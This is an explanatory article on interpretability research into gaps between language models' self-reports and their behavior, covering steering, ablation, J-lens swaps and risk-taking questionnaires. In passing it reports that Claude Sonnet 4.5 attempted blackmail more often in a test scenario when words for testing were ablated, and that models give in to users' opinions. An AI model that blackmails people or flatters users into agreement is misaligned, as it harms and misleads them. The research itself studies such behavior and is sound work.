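# Dissociations Between What Language Models Report and What Their Behavior Uses

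## What it means for report and behavior to come apart

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, a passage of Spanish prose and swapped the model's internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token through many layers of arithmetic, and anyone who has the model's weights can read the intermediate numbers, called activations, and change them partway through. Researchers can therefore pick a property, change the activations that seem to encode it, and see how the change affects the model's report and its behavior. The *report* is what the model says about the property. The *behavior* is an output that depends on the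 property without naming it, such as a choice, a refusal or a continuation. If the change affects one but not the other, the result is a *dissociation*. The Spanish passage from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is a clear example.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut in testing models, which is to ask a model how it would act and treat the answer as a prediction instead of running a full behavioral evaluation. The shortcut works only if whatever produces the answer also helps produce the behavior. Earlier studies compared what models said on questionnaires with what they did in tasks, and found agreement only some of the time. Such comparisons can show that a gap exists, but they can't locate it inside the model or rule out that it comes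 from the way the researchers asked.

### What counts as a report

The simplest report is an answer to a question, such as "Which language is this?" or "How sure are you?" Questionnaires are more systematic. Researchers give models the same items that psychologists have long used with people, some of which ask directly how willing the respondent is to take risks. Researchers can also measure a model's answers without a written reply. Kocielnik and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, which reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

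Models also report things without being asked. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and in that text they sometimes remark that a scenario looks like a test. As evidence, these remarks have a different weakness from answers to questions. A model asked a question will give some reply, whether or not the reply reflects anything in the model. The absence of an unprompted remark, however, proves little, because a model can have the information and not mention it.

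What a dissociation shows also depends on what the report is about. "This passage is in Spanish" describes the input, and anyone who reads Spanish can check it. "I tend to take risks" is a *self-report*, a report about the model's own states, tendencies or reasons. It can be checked only against what the model does and what researchers can find in its activations. A model could also produce a fluent self-description purely from what its training text says about people and AI systems, with no input from the state it purports to describe. So a dissociation in the language case makes the report false by a public standard, whereas one in the risk case puts in doubt whether the self-report ever depended on the tendency at all.

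### Changing activations while the model runs

The models here are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, usually thousands of numbers long. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the first layer, it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token.

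Most interventions assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The usual way to find the direction is subtraction: run the model on prompts that have the property and on contrasting prompts, average the activations in each group, and take the difference. *Steering* adds a multiple of such a direction v to the residual stream h:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. *Ablation* takes a direction out. If q is a direction of length 1, then h·q measures how much of h lies along it, and the operation is

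h → h − (h·q)q

after which the component along q is exactly zero. (Some researchers ablate neurons instead, fixing them at a neutral value.) For a direction that reliably mediates a behavior, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two expectations: adding it should induce the behavior, and projecting it out should suppress it. These are separate tests. Steering shows that a direction *can* drive an output, perhaps at a strength the model never reaches by itself. Ablation is the better guide to what the model was relying on, though it does nothing where the component was absent to begin with.

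*Patching* replaces part of one run's activations with values from another run or another concept. The Spanish experiment used values from another concept. For example, if the Spanish and French directions are at right angles, and the activation measures 4 along the Spanish direction and 0.5 along the French one, the patch swaps those two values and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations without changing them. Its success shows that the information is present but does not show that the model uses it. In the language experiment, "Spanish" was about equally readable in tasks where the swap changed the answer and in tasks where it did not.

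Adding any large vector to a network's activations may disrupt the network, so experimenters need a baseline. The standard one is a random vector of equal length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any direction fixed in advance, so it should barely affect a specific concept. If it changes the output as much as the concept's vector does, the effect has little to do with the concept.

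### Two readouts of one vector

Suppose the residual stream were a vector h with two coordinates, and h = (2, 1). The report uses the readout vector (1, 0), and the behavior uses (0.1, 1). Each has a score, which is the dot product of h with its readout vector. The model gives the report, or performs the behavior, when the corresponding score is above zero.

| Intervention | h afterwards | Report score | Behavior score |
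|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Add (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.9 |
| Ablate (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Add (0, −3) | (2, −2) | 2 | −1.8 |

Adding (−3, 0) reverses the report, but the act still occurs. The behavior score falls from 1.2 to 0.9 because its readout depends slightly on the first coordinate. An experimenter will see this small change when recording probabilities, but not when recording only whether the act occurs. Adding (−13, 0) lowers the behavior score to −0.1, so the behavior reverses too and the dissociation disappears. A finding that some direction "does not affect behavior" therefore applies only to the strengths tested and the measure used, which is why Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their comparison over a sixteenfold range of strengths.

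The last row is the reverse case, where the behavior disappears and the report stays intact. An experimenter who finds both kinds of result has a *double dissociation*, in which one intervention changes only the report and another changes only the behavior.

### How one variable can pass for two

The term "double dissociation" comes from the study of brain injury. According to Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010), the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed it in 1955 because a dissociation in only one direction was too easy to explain in other ways. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones may have only one reading system, which is damaged, since rare words are harder. Two patients with opposite patterns seemed to be much better evidence of separate systems. For example, the patient HM could repeat back a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory,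 while KF could hardly hold two digits in mind but learned new material normally. Teuber went so far as to say that "conclusive proof" requires double dissociation.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. Suppose an internal variable z triggers the report when it is above 5 and the behavior when it is above 2. Lowering z from 6 to 4 stops the report but not the behavior, and raising it from 1 to 3 starts the behavior but not the report. Each intervention is selective even though the report and the behavior depend on the same variable.

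Starting both interventions from the same baseline does not rule out a single variable. At z = 4, the behavior is on and the report is off. Raising z to 6 changes only the report, and lowering it to 1 changes only the behavior. But no value of z produces the report without the behavior, since any value above 5 is also above 2. So if an intervention raises the report and lowers the behavior at once, a single variable that raises both cannot explain the result, whatever the thresholds.

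A single variable z could raise the report and lower the behavior, so opposite movement alone does not show that more than one variable is involved. Ruling out a single variable requires both patterns: one change that moves report and behavior in the same direction, and another that moves them in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner call this combination a *reversed association*. Kocielnik and colleagues produced both patterns for reported and enacted risk. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* that the combination excludes a single variable when each output is monotonic in that variable, meaning that as the variable rises, the output may rise or fall but may not switch from one to the other.

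A single variable can produce a reversed association when one output rises and then falls as the variable increases, which sometimes happens. Suppose the behavior score is p and the report score is p − p². As p goes from 0.2 to 0.4, both scores rise, the report score from 0.16 to 0.24. As p goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the behavior score rises but the report score falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Kadlec and van Rooij use this curve to show that even if two distinct processes produce such a pattern, they need not be independent. The report score here could be the sum of two quantities, p and −p², with the second determined entirely by the first. Steering could plausibly produce a similar curve, because steering too strongly can garble a model's text, so that a score rises with steering strength and then collapses.

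Psychologists have had to withdraw many claims on these grounds. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) found that much of the support for dual-process theories of reasoning, and most of the evidence for two systems of category learning, disappears under realistic assumptions. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, go further and argue that plotting performance on one task against performance on another can show how many quantities vary, but not how many systems produce them. On their definitions, single-system and multiple-system models can produce the same plots unless the plot is exactly flat or vertical, and distinguishing a flat line from a very slight slope takes a lot of data.

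Researchers studying language models want to know whether the thing a report purports to describe, such as a disposition to take risks, is among the things that drive the behavior. The number of separate subsystems is less interesting, since nobody doubts that thousands of dimensions vary inside a model. Davies takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that seems closer to the situation of language models: two patients with blind patches in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation, though it would be odd to credit each patch of the field with its own subsystem. Activation space is continuous in much the same way. Davies's view of double dissociation fits the researchers' question well, because he treats it as evidence that shifts support between explanations and whose force depends on which explanations are being considered.

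### Three rival accounts

Kocielnik and colleagues list three explanations for a gap between what a model says about itself and what it does.

The first account is that the model computes the report and the behavior from *separate representations*. The two-coordinate example comes close to this, since the report used one coordinate and the behavior used almost entirely the other. If the account is right, directions that change the report should be nearly orthogonal to directions that change the behavior, and removing one set should leave the effect of the other intact. By the last layers, however, the residual stream mostly encodes the next token, so any two outputs that differ in wording will look separate there, and the account is only interesting if it also holds in earlier layers.

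On the second account, report and behavior both come from *one representation, read out differently*. The simplest version is the variable z with its two thresholds. A strong enough push on the shared variable should change both outputs (lowering z from 6 to 1 switches off both report and behavior), so a direction that changes the report at every usable dose but never changes the behavior is evidence against this account.

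The third account is that the gap arises from asking in different contexts. A questionnaire item and a card game are different prompts, and they may not put the model in comparable states. Steering only partly removes this worry. Researchers can add the same vector at the same strength in both settings, but the starting states may still differ. Suppose report and behavior depend on the same variable, and each occurs only when it is above 5. The questionnaire sets the variable at 6, and the game sets it at 9. Subtracting 3 from each leaves 3 and 6, so the report stops but the behavior continues. An experimenter would record a dissociation, even though the model has a single representation and uses it the same way in both settings. Putting the questionnaire and the game in one conversation would make the contexts more similar, but the model's choices might then follow from the answer it has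 just given, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that they share a representation.

The accounts can also be true together, in different proportions for different properties.

### The same dispute about people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their own actions. They argued that people base their explanations on general ideas about what would plausibly make someone act that way, without any real access to the process. There is a similar worry that a language model bases its self-description on its training text, without access to the process behind its behavior.

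Blindsight is the starker case. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but correctly guess what is there far more often than they would by chance. In early experiments, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues asked a patient known as DB to reach for flashes of light whose position he could only guess. His finger went close to the targets, and he could also tell an X from an O, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*.

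Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe two views: that blindsight is vision without awareness, and that it is faint conscious vision in people who have become very reluctant to say "I see it". The second view matches the two-threshold example with a high threshold for the report. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, favored the second view after testing a patient called GR. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* notes similar evidence from other studies, in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients can answer on a graded scale instead of choosing between "seen" and "not seen".

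A strict criterion for reporting probably doesn't fully explain why patients' reports and choices differ. Patients are better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether anything was there, even after statistical correction for bias. The patient GY could respond to a stimulus in his blind field, but fell to chance when asked to give the *opposite* of what it showed. Derrien and colleagues also describe a reverse pattern, "blindsense", in which patients accurately report feeling that something is present but fail every forced choice about it. This pattern appeared in half of one group of patients and is still disputed. If it survives further testing, a weak signal and a strict criterion will not be enough to explain it.

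## Naming a text's language and writing in it

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic exchanged two directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's residual stream, one for "Spanish" and one for "French". The model then called a Spanish passage French but continued writing in Spanish. What this result means depends heavily on how the researchers found the directions. For "Spanish", they looked for the change in activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later in the text. Subtracting average activations would instead have given them a direction that separates Spanish text from French text, regardless of what the model does with the difference.

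### From a small change to a word

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t, and change it by a small vector δ. The change passes through the remaining layers. It shifts the final residual stream at position t and also at later positions t′, because a transformer's attention layers carry information forward from earlier tokens. If δ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

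shift at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in parentheses is called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects whatever that prompt happens to require. Some direction might raise the score of "French" by 2 after a question about wine and lower it by 2 after a question about tango. That is no general disposition to say "French", and averaging cancels it. The researchers therefore averaged over positions t, over every position t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text like that on which models first train:

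J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one square matrix for each layer. To turn an activation into words, they apply the matrix and then the model's own last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

From right to left, J_ℓ estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer, norm rescales the result, W_U converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*. It replaces all the layers above ℓ with a single matrix and produces a ranked list of tokens.

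Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. A small push along v_French, the row for "French", raises the score of "French" more, on average, than an equally small push in any other direction. The directions used in the Spanish experiment were J-lens vectors.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next word in most layers, which suits its purpose. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens ranks "spider" high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

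### How to swap two words

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors will reproduce any activation whatever. To pick out a part of the activation that is specially tied to words, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts. The *J-space* is the set of points of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a at least zero

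where k is usually no more than 25. It is not a flat subspace. Two points in it can add up to a point outside it, since their sum may need 50 vectors. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, which an algorithm approximates by choosing vectors that best rebuild the activation. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It also has recognizable content only in a band of layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network to shortly before the end, where the readout turns into the next token.

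The swap needs to know how much "Spanish" and how much "French" an activation contains. J-lens vectors for related words overlap, so a dot product with each would count the overlap twice. The researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V†h
h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the pair of amounts c that best reproduces h from the two vectors, and σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose v_Spanish = (1, 0, 0), v_French = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4.3, 0.4, 7). Then h is 4 times v_Spanish plus 0.5 times v_French, plus a third component of 7 that neither vector contributes to, so c is (4, 0.5). The dot product of h with v_French is 2.9, which overstates the amount of French because the two vectors overlap. Swapping the amounts gives (0.5, 4), and the patched activation is (2.9, 3.2, 7).

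As a first check, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. It thought of soccer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby, and similar swaps worked across 14 categories. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, since the method finds directions by their effect on words.

### One passage, several tasks

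The language experiment used eight short prose passages, each in an obvious language that the text did not name. The researchers gave the model different tasks with the same passage and applied the same kind of swap each time. The results below are for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
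| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the stated language and the answers that depended on it changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the continuation and the detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed.

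The author and currency questions also serve as a control for the swap's strength. The swap changed "Peseta" to "Franc", so it was more than strong enough to affect other uses of the same fact. Something about writing Spanish makes it insensitive to this intervention.

The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's activations stayed intact and the model could still attend to the Spanish words while it wrote. The same intact passage was available when it answered "Victor Hugo", yet that answer followed the swapped label. So the model seems to draw on different sources for the two tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish that it would still write in Spanish after a swap at every token of the passage.

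### Where to break a line

A second experiment from the same paper made the swap at every position. A model has to track how many characters the current line contains to properly continue text with lines of roughly fixed width. The researchers used eleven multi-line passages and asked the model to continue the text, to say how long a line was, or to give the first letter of that number.

For one passage, the model stated a length of 46. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, and the answer became 65, close to the expected 66. The first-letter answer changed from F to S, but the line break in the continuation stayed where it was. Across the passages, both answers reliably followed the swapped count, but the line breaks did not.

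The swap is weaker evidence here than in the language experiment. Number words were essentially absent from the J-lens readout while the model was continuing the text, so the swap had little to act on. It is more telling that the model broke its lines at about the right column with no sign of the count in the J-space. When the model was asked about the length, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the example passage. They appeared at even more positions when the model needed the first letter, although it never output a number.

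So "Spanish" was in the J-space during the continuation but the model didn't use it to write, whereas the count entered the J-space only when a question called for it. The researchers found the second pattern with grammar too. They put one of two questions before the same passage. When asked to predict the next word, the model chose an adjective where the syntax required one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. When asked for the next word of a passage with British spelling, it gave "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared in the readout at few positions or none.

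This is relevant to whether reports and behavior differ because researchers elicit them in different contexts. In these experiments, placing a question before a passage changed the activations on the passage, even though its wording stayed the same. Asking about a property therefore changes the model's internal state as well as reading it out.

The J-space can also change while the model's other representation of the text changes little. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They ran similar tests on verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 examples of each. The instruction raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The researchers also used a probe for the property, from which they had removed the J-space component. The instruction moved the probe's output by about one standard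 deviation at most, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six. Real past-tense sentences moved it by six, even though "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

### Behavior that moves with the report

The results don't divide into what the model says and what it does. Naming Victor Hugo counts as behavior because it depends on the passage's language without stating it, but it changed along with the report. The model's answer "Yes, the passage switches language" did not change, even though it is a statement about the text.

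J-space swaps also changed other behavior. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in J-space during the question about the web-spinning animal, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, the model had just chosen option A, and the prompt said that the outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to answer with one letter, and words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the readout. Swapping these plans between the happy and sad prompts reversed its choice in both. Swaps sometimes affected writing too. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout contained "fight" as the planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed as well.

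The effect extends to behavior that matters more in practice. Ablating words for fakery and testing made Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt blackmail more often in a test scenario. Training Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if asked to reflect made it more honest when it was not asked to reflect.

The researchers tested the swap on 50 prompts that, like the spider question, have one unstated intermediate step. The answer implied by the new intermediate ranked first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If swapping the intermediates worked because the vector for "ant" already contains some of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

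They also tested the same swap across many operations. If "China" replaces "France", the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words at normal strength. The model might do its small-number arithmetic outside the J-space, or it might use directions that don't match the vectors for those words. A failed swap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, which is why the successful questions in the language experiment are so important.

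The researchers' rule is that the J-space matters when a task passes information to an operation that the prompt specifies, but not when the processing is routine, or "automatic". They also suggest using independence from the J-space as a working definition of automatic processing, and concede that this only partly matches what is automatic for people. That definition makes it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. To make the claim informative, the researchers would need a way to predict which tasks will bypass it, and they say that they don't have one.

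### The small part that drives the report

The swaps so far show that J-lens vectors can change a report, but perhaps any direction associated with "Rugby" would do the same. To test this, the researchers built concept vectors without using the J-lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder.

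The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item and names it. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. (The plain J-lens vectors managed 88%.)

Even the 5% seems to have come through the J-space. A change outside the J-space in one layer can cause later layers to write the concept back into it. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

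This result is partly built into the method, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions with large average effects on words, and the outcome was whether the model said a word. Equal scaling doesn't remove that advantage. A harder test used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate, so the swapped concept was not the word the model had to output. The J-space part of the intermediate's vector held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. The J-space part still has a much larger effect than the remainder, but the gap is narrower than for plain naming.

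Neither test measured what the remaining 93% of "Spanish" does in routine behavior. It plausibly keeps the prose Spanish, but the paper reports no intervention that would show this by making the model write French while it still calls the passage Spanish.

### Which abilities survive without the J-space

Besides swapping individual concepts, the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, over a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They excluded vectors for words among the ten most likely outputs of an unmodified run, so that the ablation would not simply erase the word the model was about to say. They then widened the band of layers to strengthen the ablation, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

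Several scores stayed near normal even under the heaviest ablation. These included judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and extracting an answer from a given passage. The damaged tasks included completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarizing, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. On these, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate fell almost to zero. (Suppressing the J-space also makes the model's talk of experience more detached.)

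The ablation left ordinary prose mostly intact. When it changed the next word, the model tended to lose a conclusion about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote a fluent, plausible sentence, but a more generic one.

Performance on arithmetic word problems fell far less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps replacing intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This is relevant to unprompted reports because it suggests that written reasoning is sometimes part of how the model reaches its answer, rather than just a commentary on the process.

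The tasks that survived fit the routine/flexible distinction fairly well, with some awkward cases. Anthropic's plain-language summary includes recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet trivia questions were among the tasks that suffered. Another distinction may fit about as well. In nearly all the tasks that survived, the answer was in the prompt or was one of a few options, whereas in the damaged ones the model had to produce new content. Removing directions that promote words could plausibly make it harder to produce an answer than to select one, whatever kind of thinking the task needs. Sparing the ten most likely outputs guards against the crudest form of this problem, but probably not all of it. The model's trouble with direct arithmetic answers is harder to explain this way, because those answers are very short.

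### Could a single variable explain the split?

The language experiment shows a dissociation in only one direction, so a single variable with two thresholds could explain it. A modest drop in some overall "Spanishness" might change the language the model reports without changing the language it writes in. Continuing Spanish text is also easy because the preceding words provide so much context, so one would expect that ability to fail last.

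Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that an averaged Jacobian gives a noisy estimate of the direction a model uses, so ablating that estimated direction removes only part of the concept. The same reasoning applies to a swap. Some of the Spanish may remain, and the writing may need only a little of it. The researchers could test this by increasing the strength of the swap until the prose either changed language or became incoherent. Doubling the strength made 25 failed trials succeed in the experiment with countries, months, animals and numbers, but the paper describes no such increase for the eight passages.

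A different experiment in the paper comes closer to a double dissociation. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name the country, or else name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They ablated the vector for "France" at one of two depths:

- In the early part of the J-space's range of layers, the ablation left naming almost unchanged but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it.
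- In the late part, the ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

One ablation impaired a behavior that depends on recognizing France but did not affect the report, while the other weakened the report but did not impair avoidance. The test covered 63 items, all chosen because the model originally handled them well under both instructions. With items selected this way, almost any disturbance would make avoidance look worse. To check for this, the researchers suppressed another concept from the same category by the same amount, which had a clearly smaller effect.

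Given this result, naming and avoiding probably do not both rely on a single quantity read out in the same way. The result does not settle the case of writing in Spanish, which is a very different kind of behavior. It also shows that "in the J-space" is too coarse a description, because the same word's vector can serve different purposes at different depths.

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, which limits how far the findings extend. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and a concept that takes several words may not show up at all. The researchers built an alternative, the template lens, which averages activations from passages where a given word would come next. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model changed the nationality it gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Using J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not produce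 this change. So when a J-lens intervention on a complicated concept has no effect, the method may have missed the concept.

The samples for the central result are also small. Even if all eight passages had given the expected answer, a standard 95% interval would include a true success rate as low as 63%. For eleven out of eleven, the lower limit is about 72%. A small sample is enough to show that effects this large exist, but eight passages are too few to estimate precisely how often exceptions occur.

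### Commentaries and a partial replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments, including one by Nanda.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They regard the language experiment as strong support for a similar division in the model, between reports and flexible inferences on one side and routine prediction on the other. They compare it to findings in people. Some visual illusions change what people see and say but not how they move their hands, and people will defend a choice they did not make. But they add that such a dissociation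 between acting and self-description "isn't yet sufficiently documented" for the J-space. Their caution is justified because the language of a passage is a fact about the input, and the experiment involves no self-report.

Their comments also led to new experiments. They suggested a standard method for separating deliberate from automatic responses, which the Anthropic researchers used in the test of naming and avoiding France. They also objected that the paper did not show the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that their theory predicts. In response, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names. Early layers reflected the blend roughly in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network, activations settled on one country or the other. In preliminary work, the researchers also made the last word of a sequence depend on the first and found that J-space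 ablation hurt the model's prediction only when other words came between the two.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, writing for the research organization Eleos AI, accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form one system. J-lens vectors might influence many processes simply because the method selects influential directions, and each might do so by a different route. If there is a common mechanism, a finding about how the model reports that a text is in Spanish is some guide to how it reports its confidence or habits; otherwise, each kind of report needs its own experiment.

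Nanda finds the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing, and his group repeated several of the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens computed from 25 prompts. Dehaene and colleagues include his results, which were mixed:

- Swapping the item the model was about to name had a positive but weak effect.
- Instructions to hold a concept in mind changed the readout with moderate success.
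- Tests with intermediate concepts in other languages worked, both for reading the concept and for swapping it, and so did a test with misspelled words.
- Questions with an unstated intermediate looked weakly successful at first, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate.
- Tests of planned rhymes and of arithmetic steps failed.

Nanda suspects that his intermediate-step questions were too easy. In pairs such as France and Paris, the vector for the country may be close to the vector for its capital, so swapping one would partly swap the other. The Anthropic researchers ruled out nearly the same explanation for Sonnet 4.5 by comparing depths, but it remains open for Qwen. Nanda thinks the outright failures may have come from mistakes by his group or from using a weaker model. His group also computed a lens for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B,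 from only four prompts. They found that it did reasonably well but did not check it closely.

In the smaller Qwen model, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, which the original paper had not reported. Steering against these tokens made the model more likely to miss a pun or drop a rhyme. The tests covered three kinds of ambiguity, with two prompts for each and 50 completions per prompt. Ablating the same tokens had very little effect. Ablation is the better guide to what a model relies on, so the steering result may show only that strong enough steering can spoil a response. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

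None of the replications he lists covers the eight language passages or the eleven line-length passages. Repeating those tests would take little work, because Anthropic has released its code and prompts, and a J-lens computed from ten prompts performs almost as well as one computed from a thousand.

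## Describing oneself as a risk-taker and taking risks

The language experiments did not involve self-reports. Self-reports about risk-taking can be tested because psychologists have both questionnaires in which people report how much risk they take and games that measure how much they actually take. Researchers first gave both to language models without changing the models' activations.

### What the answers predict

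*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested twelve instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests). The models filled in one questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. They then did several tasks adapted from psychology. The risk-taking task was the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards add points, but a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round.

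Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models described themselves consistently, and instruction tuning had made their Big Five answers about 40% less variable, but their self-descriptions predicted little about their behavior. When the researchers prompted the models to adopt a highly self-regulated persona, self-reported self-regulation rose, but the number of cards the models turned over didn't reliably change.

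This test is harsh because Big Five traits predict specific behaviors weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked narrower questions, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this particular game. They tested eleven models, each under 54 conditions that varied the sampling settings, system prompt and question wording, and correlated stated attitudes or intentions with behavior within each model.

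| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Columbia Card Task | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, which people also tend to misreport, the average within a conversation was 0.40, compared with about 0.47 for people. Under the same conditions, the figure for the best Big Five trait was no higher than 0.07 on any of the other three tasks.

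When giving in to users, the models seem to have followed the answers they had just given, since their behavior changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. For the card task, the fall from 0.22 to 0.12 is small enough to be chance. Kocielnik and colleagues describe self-reports as stable between sessions on all four tasks, but the correlation between sessions was only 0.23 for self-reports on the card task and 0.41 for the number of cards. If these figures are treated as the reliabilities of the two measures, even a perfect underlying link would produce a correlation of only about √(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.31. The 0.12 therefore doesn't rule out a connection.

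Two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across sessions when the researchers pooled the tasks. Giving the models detailed personas usually made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the link to behavior in any model that had lost it.

### Nine ways to build a direction for risk

To find out where the gap arises, Kocielnik and colleagues applied the same steering during questionnaires and games to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B).

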